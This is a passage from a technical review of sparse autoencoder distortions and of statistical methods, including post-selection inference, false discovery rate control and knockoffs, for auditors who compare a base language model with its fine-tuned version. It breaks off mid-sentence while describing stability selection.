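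A larger test used activations generated from 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features, so a researcher comparing the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would have rejected the true features. An SAE that began training with too many active latents recovered when the number was lowered to 11, but one that began with too few kept many mixed latents.

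The correct L0 for a real model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it using the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. This average rises when many latents contain the same features. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the correct L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it suggests an L0 of about 200 to 250, whereas most public SAEs they examined had an L0 below 100. Classifiers built from a few latents also performed best at an L0 of around 200.

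The exact figure is doubtful because the curve is nearly flat over a wide range for some layers, and at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. In the spelling experiments, too, the first-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. The proxy is more useful for ruling out an L0 that is much too low than for finding the best one. Still, the result raises a concern about the crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained on the next layer of the same model, because their L0 was about 100. Their BatchTopK crosscoder avoided most false attributions, but many of its latents may be mixtures of features.

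Using the same L0 for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison. If fine-tuning makes a model represent more features at once, an L0 that suits the base model may be too low for the fine-tuned one. Its latents would then mix features more, and many would have no close match in the base model's dictionary even if the features they mix did. An auditor can look for this by training several SAEs per model at different L0 values and checking whether the apparent difference remains.

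### Which distortions need an L1 penalty

Shrinkage is the only distortion covered so far that requires an L1 penalty. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK fixes shrinkage but leaves most of the other distortions, and it can make hedging worse.

| Distortion | With an L1 penalty | With a limit on active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Yes | No |
| Splitting | Yes | Yes |
| Absorption | Yes, and even partial absorption lowers the penalty | Yes, but it frees a latent only when the general one falls silent |
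| Hedging between positively correlated features | A strong penalty can prevent it | Yes |
| Hedging between features that avoid or imply each other | Yes | Yes |
| Mixing because L0 is too low | Possible, but the penalty sets L0 only indirectly | Yes |

An L1 penalty can reduce hedging between positively correlated features, because a latent that mixes them fires on more texts and so increases the penalty. In the artificial example, a strong penalty removed hedging but a weak one did not. This may explain why Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found less hedging in L1 SAEs than in BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma.

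JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own firing threshold, seems less sensitive to a badly chosen setting. On the artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a wide range of penalty weights led to nearly the correct L0. On Gemma, JumpReLU performed much better than BatchTopK when L0 was high, probably because BatchTopK applies a single threshold to all latents. Both performed poorly when L0 was low.

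### Is there one correct dictionary?

These distortions would matter less if larger dictionaries approached a final list of features. Leask and colleagues tested whether they do. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be broken into smaller ones.

SAE stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by inserting latents from a larger one. If the reconstruction improves, the inserted latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the new latent duplicates it. In GPT-2 small, latents whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with an SAE of 768 latents. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest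 counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3.

The researchers trained both SAEs on the same layer of the same model, using equal amounts of text from the same collection. If the SAEs had come from a base model and its chat version, an auditor using this cutoff would have reported 657 new concepts, or 43 percent of the larger dictionary, even if the models were identical. Using dictionaries of equal size would remove this particular cause of spurious differences. But if one model has more features than the other, a dictionary of the same size will miss more of them.

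Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152 latents. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents and described each original direction with about four of them. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given explanations of a latent's parts picked the correct latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance.

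This is good evidence that many latents are composites, like the French contract direction described earlier, but not that their parts are the real units. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. It is also a sparse dictionary, so it tends to split and merge features too. Its latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which could mean that both found the model's basic features or that both split and merged features in the same ways.

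Leask and colleagues conclude that a dictionary can be useful without being canonical, and that researchers should try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. This advice is convincing for tasks with an independent measure of success. If adding a latent's direction reliably makes a model refuse, it doesn't matter for that purpose whether another dictionary would have split refusal into three parts. The advice is much less convincing for claims that a model lacks a feature. A missing latent is good evidence of a missing feature only if the dictionary is close to complete, and the stitching results show that it may not be.

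### Nested dictionaries

The most successful remedy for absorption so far is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the design. The first latents in the dictionary form a small SAE, which sits inside a larger one, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each of these has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. For a BatchTopK version, apart from a term that revives inactive latents, the loss is

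$$L = \sum_m \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and the sum runs over the chosen sizes.

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first and the latent for "short" is among the last. If the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", the small SAE cannot reconstruct the S component there, and its error rises. Training therefore pushes the general latent to keep firing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that on Gemma 2 2B the nested design cut first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explained variance fell by only two percentage points. Absorption grew worse in wider dictionaries for other designs, but not for Matryoshka SAEs. *HiPACE* (2026), a paper on measuring absorption, reports that Matryoshka variants did best in SAEBench at moderate L0 values.

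But hedging increases, because the inner SAEs are narrow. Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from the general latent's encoder, so that the latent does not activate when that feature is present, whereas hedging adds some. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore weighted each level of the loss separately to make the two errors cancel. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level produced a nearly perfect dictionary.

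On Gemma, they trained SAEs with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs scored higher on several benchmarks than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption stayed low. But one weight per level cannot always balance the errors for every feature, since features differ in how often they occur together. This also matters to an auditor, because if fine-tuning changes how often two features occur together, weights that worked for the base model may no longer work for the fine-tuned one.

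Nesting doesn't guarantee that two training runs produce the same latents, either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that nested dictionaries still contain redundant and unstable latents, and introduces a method meant to extract a reliable core. After each training run, the method ranks the latents in the innermost level by how strongly they affect the model's next-token predictions. It keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90 percent of the total effect, copies their encoder directions into a new SAE, freezes them and trains everything else again. In seven runs on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, the method selected 197 latents in both of the last two runs.

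SAEs that start from this core do better on several SAEBench tests, and an auditor could use the same core at different sparsity levels without matching its latents again. But the agreement is partly a product of the method, because each run inherits frozen encoder directions from the one before. The selection also favours latents with large effects on ordinary text, so a feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour would probably be left out.

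## Testing a latent after the same data suggested it

The distortions described so far arise during training, but searching the finished dictionary for interesting latents adds a different kind of error. Suppose an auditor wants to know which latents fire more on a chat model's dishonest replies than on its honest ones. For each latent, the auditor computes a z-score, which is the difference in average activation divided by its standard error. The auditor then picks the latent with the highest z-score and reports its p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the latent had nothing to do with dishonesty.

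### The largest of many scores

That p-value would be correct for a latent the auditor had named in advance. But if the dictionary has 1,000 latents and none is related to dishonesty, about 50 will still pass a test at the 5 percent level. If the scores are independent, the largest will be around 3.2, which has an ordinary one-sided p-value of 0.0007. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, the size Minder and colleagues used, about 3,700 would pass and the largest score would be around 4.3.

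In statistics, double dipping means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Interpretability researchers have many opportunities to do this. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes correlating latents with task labels as the most direct way to validate them, but warns that this method suffers badly from multiple testing.

Selection also inflates effect sizes. Suppose the true effects of the 1,000 latents are normally distributed around zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The largest estimate will be about 4.6 standard errors, but that latent's true effect will on average be only half as large. An auditor who repeats the measurement on new text will see the effect shrink, even though the model has not changed.

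Confidence intervals fail for the same reason. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated many candidates, picked the one with the highest score and computed an ordinary 90 percent interval for it. When no candidate had a real effect, the interval contained the true value in less than 1 percent of the simulations. This rose to 78 percent with a medium signal and 89 percent with a strong one, close to the intended 90 percent. Double dipping therefore harms marginal results far more than overwhelming ones.

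### Choosing and testing on different data

The simplest remedy is data splitting, in which the auditor chooses a latent using one part of the data and computes the p-value on the rest. The ordinary p-value is valid because the second part had no influence on the choice. This holds however the auditor chose the latent, even if they read examples and changed their mind several times.

Using half the data to choose a latent and the other half to test it makes the confidence intervals $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.4, times as wide as they would be with all the data. The choice may also be worse because it uses less data. Splitting requires more than one observation per latent, so it can't be done with a published table that gives only one score for each.

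### Correcting for a choice made by the lasso

Researchers can sometimes use all the data for both selection and testing, then correct for the selection. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2013) shows how to do this when the lasso selects the variables. The method compares the observed result only with datasets in which the lasso would have selected the same variables.

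Let the outcome $y$ be normal with known variance $\sigma^2$, and let the lasso minimise $\tfrac12\lVert y - Xb\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k |b_k|$. Suppose it selects the set of variables $M$, with signs $s$. Their weights are then

$$b_M = (X_M^\top X_M)^{-1}(X_M^\top y - \lambda s)$$

For the lasso to make this selection, the weight of each selected variable must have the sign given in $s$, and the inner product of each omitted variable with the residual must lie between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. These conditions are all linear inequalities in $y$, so the datasets that lead to the same selection and signs form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, $\{y : Ay \le u\}$.

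Now take the ordinary regression coefficient of one selected variable. It has the form $\eta^\top y$ for some vector $\eta$ that depends only on $X$ and $M$. Lee and colleagues split $y$ into this coefficient and a remainder $z$ that is independent of it. If we hold $z$ fixed and change only the coefficient, the data move along a straight line, which stays inside the polyhedron between two limits, $V^-$ and $V^+$. Given the selection, the coefficient therefore follows a normal distribution with everything outside these limits cut off. If its true value is $\beta$ and $\tau = \sigma\lVert\eta\rVert$, then

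$$P(\eta^\top y \le t \mid \text{selection}, z) = \frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\beta}{\tau}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{V^- - \beta}{\tau}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{V^+ - \beta}{\tau}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{V^- - \beta}{\tau}\right)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives a p-value, and the values of $\beta$ that the test does not reject form a confidence interval.

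The correction is easiest to see when researchers test the latent with the highest of many independent z-scores. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the highest score then has a normal distribution cut off below at the second-highest. If the top two scores are 3.2 and 3.0, the corrected p-value is $P(Z > 3.2)/P(Z > 3.0) = 0.00069/0.00135$, or 0.51, so the result is no longer significant. If the highest score were 6 and the second-highest were still 3.0, the corrected p-value would be below one in a million. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) offers a method that also produces a corrected effect size, without needing a separate mathematical description of each selection rule.

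Lee and colleagues tried their method on data from diabetes patients, where the lasso had selected four variables. For the strong effects, the corrected intervals were almost the same as the uncorrected ones, while data splitting made them 1.4 times as wide. One of the four variables, a blood measurement, looked significant only before the correction. The method is much less attractive for variables that the lasso only just selected, because their coefficients lie close to a limit, where many true values are compatible with the data, and the intervals can become enormous. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average width of the intervals is infinite.

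A more basic problem is that even an exact p-value can't certify a latent as a feature. It tests the variable's coefficient in a regression on the variables that the lasso selected, whether or not they are the right ones. In the French contract example, the lasso chooses a single composite latent halfway between the French and legal directions. In a regression on that latent alone, the true coefficient is $\sqrt 2$, so a valid test that controls for the search should reject zero, even though the latent matches neither feature.

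The method also doesn't extend easily to SAE training, which involves millions of gradient steps and has no simple polyhedron describing the selection event. *Inference after black box selection* (2019) avoids this problem for other complicated procedures by learning how the probability of selection depends on the data. This would take a lot of compute if every trial run required training another dictionary.

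### Allowing for every possible choice

Another approach is to make the intervals wide enough to hold for every candidate at once, so that it doesn't matter which one the analyst picks, or why. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) applies this to regression, where a variable's coefficient changes with the other variables in the model. With $p$ candidate variables there are up to $p\,2^{p-1}$ coefficients to cover, which is more than ten million for $p = 20$. Many of them are closely related, so the intervals needn't be as wide as they would for that many unrelated coefficients. Their width grows at a rate between $\sqrt{\log p}$ and $\sqrt p$, depending on how the variables overlap. In the diabetes example they were 1.36 times as wide as the uncorrected ones. The exact calculation is practical only up to about 20 variables, but cruder upper bounds are available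 for larger problems.

An auditor who scores each latent separately has an easier task, because the intervals only need to cover one number per latent. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of candidates. At the 5 percent level, this raises the two-sided cutoff from 1.96 to 4.06 for 1,000 latents and to 4.97 for 73,728. The intervals for the larger dictionary are about two and a half times as wide as usual, which is tolerable given that the auditor can then search the whole dictionary. Auditors often don't need to avoid every false finding, and the next section covers methods that limit the share of false findings instead.

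Simultaneous intervals are also less reliable when the auditor has picked the wrong latent. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one real effect among many null ones. Their Bonferroni intervals, meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time, did so 98 percent of the time overall, but only 81 percent of the time when a null candidate had the highest score. This can happen because the guarantee is an average over good and bad choices. Conditional methods and data splitting don't have this problem.

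### Splitting a single number

Data thinning makes it possible to split even a single score. Suppose a latent's score $Y$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and known variance $\sigma^2$. The analyst chooses a fraction $\epsilon$, draws a random number $\zeta$ with mean zero and variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2$, and computes

$$Y_{\mathrm{sel}} = \epsilon Y + \zeta, \qquad Y_{\mathrm{test}} = Y - Y_{\mathrm{sel}}$$

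The added noise cancels the correlation between the two parts, so they are independent. Both still contain information about $\mu$. The analyst can pick the latent with the highest $Y_{\mathrm{sel}}$ and test it with $Y_{\mathrm{test}}$. This would work for the table of published scores that data splitting couldn't handle. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that ordinary splitting and thinning are two cases of the same principle.

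A related method, data fission, allows the two parts to depend on each other and corrects for that dependence in the test. It covers more kinds of data but usually makes the test harder to compute. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) points out that both methods require a known variance when the data are normal. If the analyst uses the wrong variance, some of the chance variation in the first part carries over into the second. The random draw also affects which latent is selected, so two analysts with the same table may test different latents, and an analyst could be tempted to redraw until a preferred latent passes the test.

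For language models, splitting documents is usually the better choice. Text is plentiful, whereas the distribution of a model's activations is unknown.

### When the hypothesis itself comes from the data

Training creates latents from the data, whereas the candidate variables in a regression exist before the model is fit. The closest parallel in statistics is testing after clustering, where an algorithm sorts observations into groups and an analyst then tests whether the groups differ.

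*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) illustrates the problem with 100 points of pure noise in two dimensions. An algorithm that groups neighbouring points will always find groups with different averages, so an ordinary test reports far too many significant differences. Data splitting does not help. Gao and colleagues clustered one set of points, assigned each point in a second set to its nearest neighbour's group, and ran the test only on the second set. The test still failed badly, because each new point's position had decided which group it joined.

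Their solution is again to condition on the selection. They imagine moving the two groups closer together or farther apart, and find the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same groups. In one example, the groups were 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have returned them at any distance above 2.8. The p-value is then the probability that the distance is at least 4, given that it is above 2.8.

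Testing a latent on new text can also be circular. Suppose a latent responds to a direction along which the activations contain only standard normal noise, and it fires whenever the value exceeds 1. On any new set of texts, the average along this direction will be about 1.5 where the latent fires and $-0.3$ where it doesn't. The difference is large and reproducible, but it exists only because the encoder used the same activations to determine where the latent fires.

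Latent Scaling, which measures how much of a latent is present in each model, can also produce a spurious difference. Suppose a crosscoder latent's encoder reads only the chat model, and the activations along the latent's direction are independent noise in both models. When the latent fires, the chat model's noise points along that direction, but the base model's noise on average does not. The base-to-chat ratio is therefore zero, and the latent counts as chat-specific no matter how many new documents are tested. The effect should be smaller between a real base model and its chat version, since most of what interferes with a latent is common to both. Still, the safest evidence comes from information the encoder never received, such as human labels for the texts or the model's behaviour after an intervention.

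*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) extends the conditional approach to a setting closer to dictionaries, giving valid tests when a pretrained neural encoder transforms the data and an algorithm then clusters the result. Because the encoder is fixed, the method corrects for the clustering but not for learning the encoder.

Thinning is another option after clustering, because every observation appears in both parts. Neufeld and colleagues tried it and several alternatives on gene activity in blood cells. In a sample with two real cell types, the uncorrected test flagged 800 of 1,000 genes, and the corrected ones flagged between 644 and 714. In a sample with only one cell type, where almost no genes should have differed, thinning did better than the uncorrected test, but its p-values were still somewhat too small, probably because the gene counts did not follow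 the distribution the method assumes. Strong differences mostly remain significant after any of these corrections, but the results in doubtful cases depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

### Testing the latents of a frozen dictionary

These results suggest a fairly simple procedure for an auditor with enough text. The auditor trains the dictionary on one set of documents and freezes it, uses a second set to choose the latents and decide exactly what to test, and computes the results on a third. Once the dictionary is frozen, a latent is a fixed function of the text, so quantities such as its Latent Scaling ratio have a definite true value that the auditor can estimate from new documents without selection bias.

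*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses such a three-way split for SAEs on two small Pythia models, with 60 percent of 1,200 text sequences for training, 20 percent for choosing latents and 20 percent for testing them. The first search returned twelve "most selective" latents whose top tokens appeared only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too rarely for a useful intervention. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes a similar division for social science, in which an SAE trained on outside text supplies the hypotheses and researchers test them on their own sample.

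Precision depends mainly on the number of documents, because tokens in the same document are not independent: a story about a shipwreck, for example, mentions the sea repeatedly. Suppose each test document has 500 tokens, and the measurements on two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the average is then $1 + 499 \times 0.05$, or about 26, times as large as it would be for independent tokens. Correcting for this reduces a z-score of 5, computed as if tokens were independent, to about 1.

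For Latent Scaling, this means adding up each document's contribution first. With latent activations $f_t$ and decoder direction $d$, let document $i$ contribute

$$A_i = \sum_t f_t\,(d \cdot y_t^{\mathrm{base}}), \qquad B_i = \sum_t f_t\,(d \cdot y_t^{\mathrm{chat}})$$

where the sums run over its tokens. The estimated ratio and its approximate standard error are

$$\hat\nu = \frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i B_i}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\nu) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \hat\nu B_i)^2}}{\left|\sum_i B_i\right|}$$

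Alternatively, the auditor can use a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole documents at random with replacement, recomputing the ratio each time and measuring how much it varies.

Suvorikova and colleagues match each latent to several counterparts in another SAE. They derive confidence intervals for the share of one latent matched to another and for the overall discrepancy between the two dictionaries. Their theorems assume that the trained SAEs are fixed, that documents are drawn independently, and that any selection of latents uses separate data. The intervals account for the same documents determining both how similar two latents are and how much weight each one gets.

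The main experiment used five SAEs with 64 latents each, trained on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for children's stories. The SAEs differed only in their random starting point and were compared on 768 stories about animals and 768 about family. The discrepancy between two SAEs has a maximum of 2, for latents that never fire together, and the method's smoothing gives even an SAE compared with itself a discrepancy of about 0.38. The average discrepancy was 1.028 on the animal stories and 1.054 on the family stories. The difference was 0.026 (95 percent confidence interval 0.023 to 0.030), so the SAEs agreed slightly but measurably less on the family stories.

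They also split the stories as an auditor would need to, choosing the ten latents that contributed most to this difference on one half and measuring their contributions on the other. All ten intervals excluded zero, and together the ten latents accounted for 17 percent of the difference. That figure would probably have been too high if they had measured the contributions on the same stories they used to choose the latents.

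In simulations with well-behaved data, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value 94.5 to 95.5 percent of the time. When one document in 200 was of a rare type with a large effect, intervals from samples of 64 documents contained the true value only 27.5 percent of the time. The rare type was absent from 145 of the 200 samples, and every interval from those samples was wrong. With 4,096 documents per sample, the figure rose to 93.5 percent. This matters for an auditor because a dangerous behaviour may well be this rare. The auditor would need about 600 randomly chosen documents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-200 case even once, and many more to measure it.

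### When sampling error is no longer the problem

Suppose the standard error of a latent's ratio is 0.03 with 1,000 documents. Researchers usually compute these ratios on far more text. With 100,000 documents of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens, the standard error falls to 0.003. Almost all of the remaining error then comes from the training objective and the choice of measure, and more text does not reduce it.

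For the concept with strengths 1 and 0.35, for instance, more training text would bring the relative norm difference closer to the 0.964 that the L1 penalty produces, not to the correct 0.825. A confidence interval would narrow around the wrong value.

Large samples also make it pointless to test whether a latent is exactly absent from the base model, because the test would reject a ratio of zero for nearly every latent. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and most directions overlap at least slightly with something the base model represents. A ratio of 0.02, which is negligible in practice, would be less than one standard error from zero with 1,000 documents but almost seven with 100,000.

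With little text, the same test fails in the opposite direction. A latent's ratio may be too noisy to distinguish from zero, and an auditor might take this as evidence that the base model lacks the concept. The fewer documents the auditor used, the more chat-only latents they would report.

An equivalence test avoids both mistakes by requiring the auditor to show that the ratio is close to zero. The auditor first states a margin $\delta$, the largest ratio they would still treat as practically zero. The null hypothesis is that the ratio lies outside the range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, and the test rejects it at the 5 percent level if the whole 90 percent confidence interval, $\hat\nu \pm 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$, lies inside that range. Drug regulators use the same kind of test to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original. The table uses a margin of 0.2, the limit that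 Minder and colleagues set for the error ratio of a chat-specific latent.

| Estimated ratio | Standard error | Test of exactly zero | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | Rejects zero | 0.045 to 0.055 | Practically absent from the base model |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Does not reject zero | −0.06 to 0.26 | Undecided |
| 0.35 | 0.003 | Rejects zero | 0.345 to 0.355 | Present in the base model |

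The test of zero gives the same result for the first and third latents, although only the third is a false alarm. It also makes the second look like the best candidate for a chat-only latent, when in fact the auditor needs more text.

The lower limit of $-\delta$ rules out the clearly negative ratios that a difference SAE can produce when fine-tuning moves a concept to a new direction.

The auditor must choose the margin before seeing the test results, because the choice can matter far more than sampling error. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder for Gemma, about 15 times as many latents had a ratio below 0.4 as below 0.2. Ideally, the auditor would base the margin on behaviour, for example by adding a latent's direction to the base model at increasing strengths and setting the margin below the point where the output starts to change. Even a well-chosen margin doesn't correct a biased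 measure. The noise latent whose encoder reads only the chat model has a true ratio of zero and would pass any equivalence test.

### What another training run would find

All of these tests hold the dictionary fixed. If the auditor retrained it from a different random start, the latent might be missing, split into several latents or merged with another. The tests would not reveal this, however many fresh documents the auditor used.

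Suvorikova and colleagues measured how much an SAE's random start affects a comparison of animal and family stories. With five SAEs, the random start contributed a standard error of 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of documents. An interval based on variation between the five SAEs ran from 0.016 to 0.037, nearly three times as wide as the one based on documents. The result held with 20 SAEs. But in three larger models, including GPT-2 small, intervals that allowed for differences between ten SAEs all included zero.

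The right sample size therefore depends on the claim. An auditor needs many documents to report that a particular latent passes a test. To report that fine-tuning introduced a concept, the auditor should also train several dictionaries, repeat the search in each, and count each training run as one observation. Even then, every run could share the same error, such as the L1 penalty shrinking a base decoder to zero each time.

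## Limiting false discoveries across thousands of latents

An auditor who screens a whole dictionary can usually tolerate a few false findings, as long as most of the list is correct. The Bonferroni correction is too strict for this, because it limits the chance of making even one false finding. The false discovery rate (FDR) fits the task better. If a procedure reports $R$ latents and $V$ of them are false, then

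$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

where the maximum sets the fraction to zero when the procedure reports nothing. If a procedure with an FDR of 10 percent reports 100 latents, one can expect about 10 of them at most to be false.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. Given $m$ p-values and a target rate $\alpha$, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $r$ whose p-value is at most $\alpha r/m$. The $r$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values are the discoveries.

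*The Statistical Compass* (2026) illustrates the difference with 20,000 genes. A Bonferroni correction at the 5 percent level requires a p-value below 0.0000025. If the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reports 400 genes at an FDR of 5 percent, the weakest needs only a p-value at or below 0.001. Even if all 20,000 genes were irrelevant, about 20 would meet that threshold by chance, which is 5 percent of 400.

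The guarantee covers the list as a whole. The weakest findings are more likely to be false than the strongest, and if an auditor reads 400 latents and reports only the eight alarming ones, the guarantee does not apply to those eight.

The procedure also needs p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a specific sense. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) proves that, for some correlated two-sided tests on normal data, the true false discovery rate exceeds a target of 1 percent. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) lists two alternatives that are valid under any dependence. One of them, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, divides the target by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$, which is about 12 for a dictionary of $m = 73{,}728$ latents.

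In practice, a bigger problem with correlated tests may be how much the share of false findings varies. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, point out that the procedure's FDR usually stays below its target even when tests are correlated, but that this average can mislead. Suppose an audit finds nothing nine times out of ten, and the tenth time reports 50 latents that are all false. Its FDR is 10 percent, but every latent it reports is false. Tests of latents on the same texts are correlated, so this could happen to an auditor.

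To apply the procedure to model diffing, the auditor can use the equivalence test described earlier to compute a p-value for each chat-only latent. A false discovery is then a latent whose presence in the base model exceeds the margin.

### Knockoffs

Testing latents one at a time can also select latents that add no information beyond the others. Suppose the auditor wants to know which latents predict whether a film review is positive. If critics tend to dislike horror films, a latent for horror will pass the test, even if it adds nothing to the latents for praise and complaint. Using the lasso to regress the label on all latents together would address this, but the lasso gives no error rate for the latents it selects.

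*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) limits false discoveries by comparing every variable with a fake copy of itself.

**Making the copies.** For each variable $X_j$, scaled to length 1, they construct a knockoff $\tilde X_j$ without looking at the outcome. If $\Sigma$ contains the correlations among the original variables, the knockoffs satisfy

$$\tilde X^\top \tilde X = \Sigma, \qquad X^\top \tilde X = \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s)$$

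The knockoff of the horror latent is therefore exactly as correlated with the complaint latent as the horror latent is. Only its correlation with the original is lower, by $s_j$. Shuffling the horror latent's activations would not work, because this would also destroy the copy's correlation with the complaint latent, and the original would then score higher just because it kept that correlation.

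**Comparing each variable with its copy.** The analyst runs the lasso on the originals and knockoffs together. Candès and colleagues use the difference in coefficient size,

$$W_j = |\hat b_j| - |\hat{\tilde b}_j|$$

A large positive $W_j$ is evidence that the original adds information about the outcome. If the original adds none, it is indistinguishable from its copy, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive.

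**Setting the threshold.** Because of this symmetry, the number of irrelevant variables with $W_j \ge t$ should be about the same as the number with $W_j \le -t$. The negative values therefore provide an estimate of how many of the positive ones are false. Let $N_+$ be the number of variables with a $W$ of at least $t$, and $N_-$ the number with a $W$ of at most $-t$. The version called knockoff+ uses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

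$$\frac{1 + N_-}{N_+} \le \alpha$$

If $N_+$ is 50 and $N_-$ is 4, the fraction is $(4 + 1)/50$, which just meets a target of 10 percent. Because of the added 1, knockoff+ can't report fewer than ten latents at that target, so it is unsuitable for an auditor who expects to find one or two latents behind a behaviour.

Barber and Candès proved that this controls the FDR in linear regression with normal noise and more observations than variables. Candès and colleagues removed these restrictions with "model-X" knockoffs, which allow any relationship between the variables and the outcome but require the analyst to know the joint distribution of the variables. That exchange seems worthwhile for language models, since unlabelled text for studying the distribution is plentiful.

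A variable counts as irrelevant here if it adds nothing given all the others. This definition excludes the horror latent, but it can also exclude useful ones. If a dictionary contains two identical latents for praise, neither adds anything given the other, so both count as irrelevant. SAEs do learn near-duplicates, and knockoffs will often miss them.

### A test on sentiment latents

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar applied model-X knockoffs to a public Pythia-70M SAE with 32,768 latents. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to these latents and their knockoffs. At a target FDR of 10 percent, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a $W$ of $-0.158$ or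 below.

The 10 percent guarantee is only approximate, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the activations followed a normal distribution. One of the strongest selected latents was active on only 5 percent of the sentences. A normal knockoff of such a latent is nonzero on practically every sentence, so it is easy to tell apart from the original. The knockoff reproduces the latent's correlations but not more complicated patterns, such as a latent that fires only when two others do. If such a pattern is related to sentiment, the original could score higher than its knockoff even though it adds no information. Candès and colleagues found in preliminary simulations that the method tolerates some errors in the assumed distribution, but activations that are mostly zero are very far from normal.

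Some of the paper's conclusions do not follow even if the guarantee holds. The paper treats the latents with the most negative $W$, down to $-0.445$, as capturing spurious relationships. But about half of all irrelevant latents should have a negative $W$ by chance, and the method depends on this. A different random draw of knockoffs could turn many of these values positive.

Failing to pass the threshold does not show that a latent carries no information about sentiment, but the paper concludes this about 75 percent of the latents. Of the 512 latents, 332 had a positive $W$ and 180 did not. If the irrelevant latents divide evenly between these two groups, at most about 180 of the positive ones are irrelevant. At least about 150 latents, or 30 percent of the total, would then have a real association, and any near-duplicates that the test missed would add to that count.

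Enkhbayar reports that the average $W$ of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of $W$ among the rest, and cites this as evidence of a clear separation, taking a ratio of 2 to 3 as meaningful. But selecting latents for their high $W$ guarantees a large ratio. If we drew all 512 values from a normal distribution around zero and selected the top quarter, the ratio would be about 2. Repeating the analysis on other sentences would be more convincing, and the dataset has about 67,000 labelled training sentences.

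Most importantly, the test is narrower than the title's question. It checks only whether a latent adds information about a label beyond the other 511 latents. A composite of two features could easily pass. A latent that captures exactly one feature of the model would fail if that feature had nothing to do with film reviews. Testing only the most active latents also excludes rare ones, which may be the ones an auditor is looking for.

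### Stability selection

Another way to limit false selections is to repeat the selection on different parts of the data and keep what recurs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, draw a random half of the observations, run a method such as the lasso on it, and record which variables it selects. They repeat this about 100 times and keep every variable that appears in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs. If the method selects $q$ of the $p$ candidates on average, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

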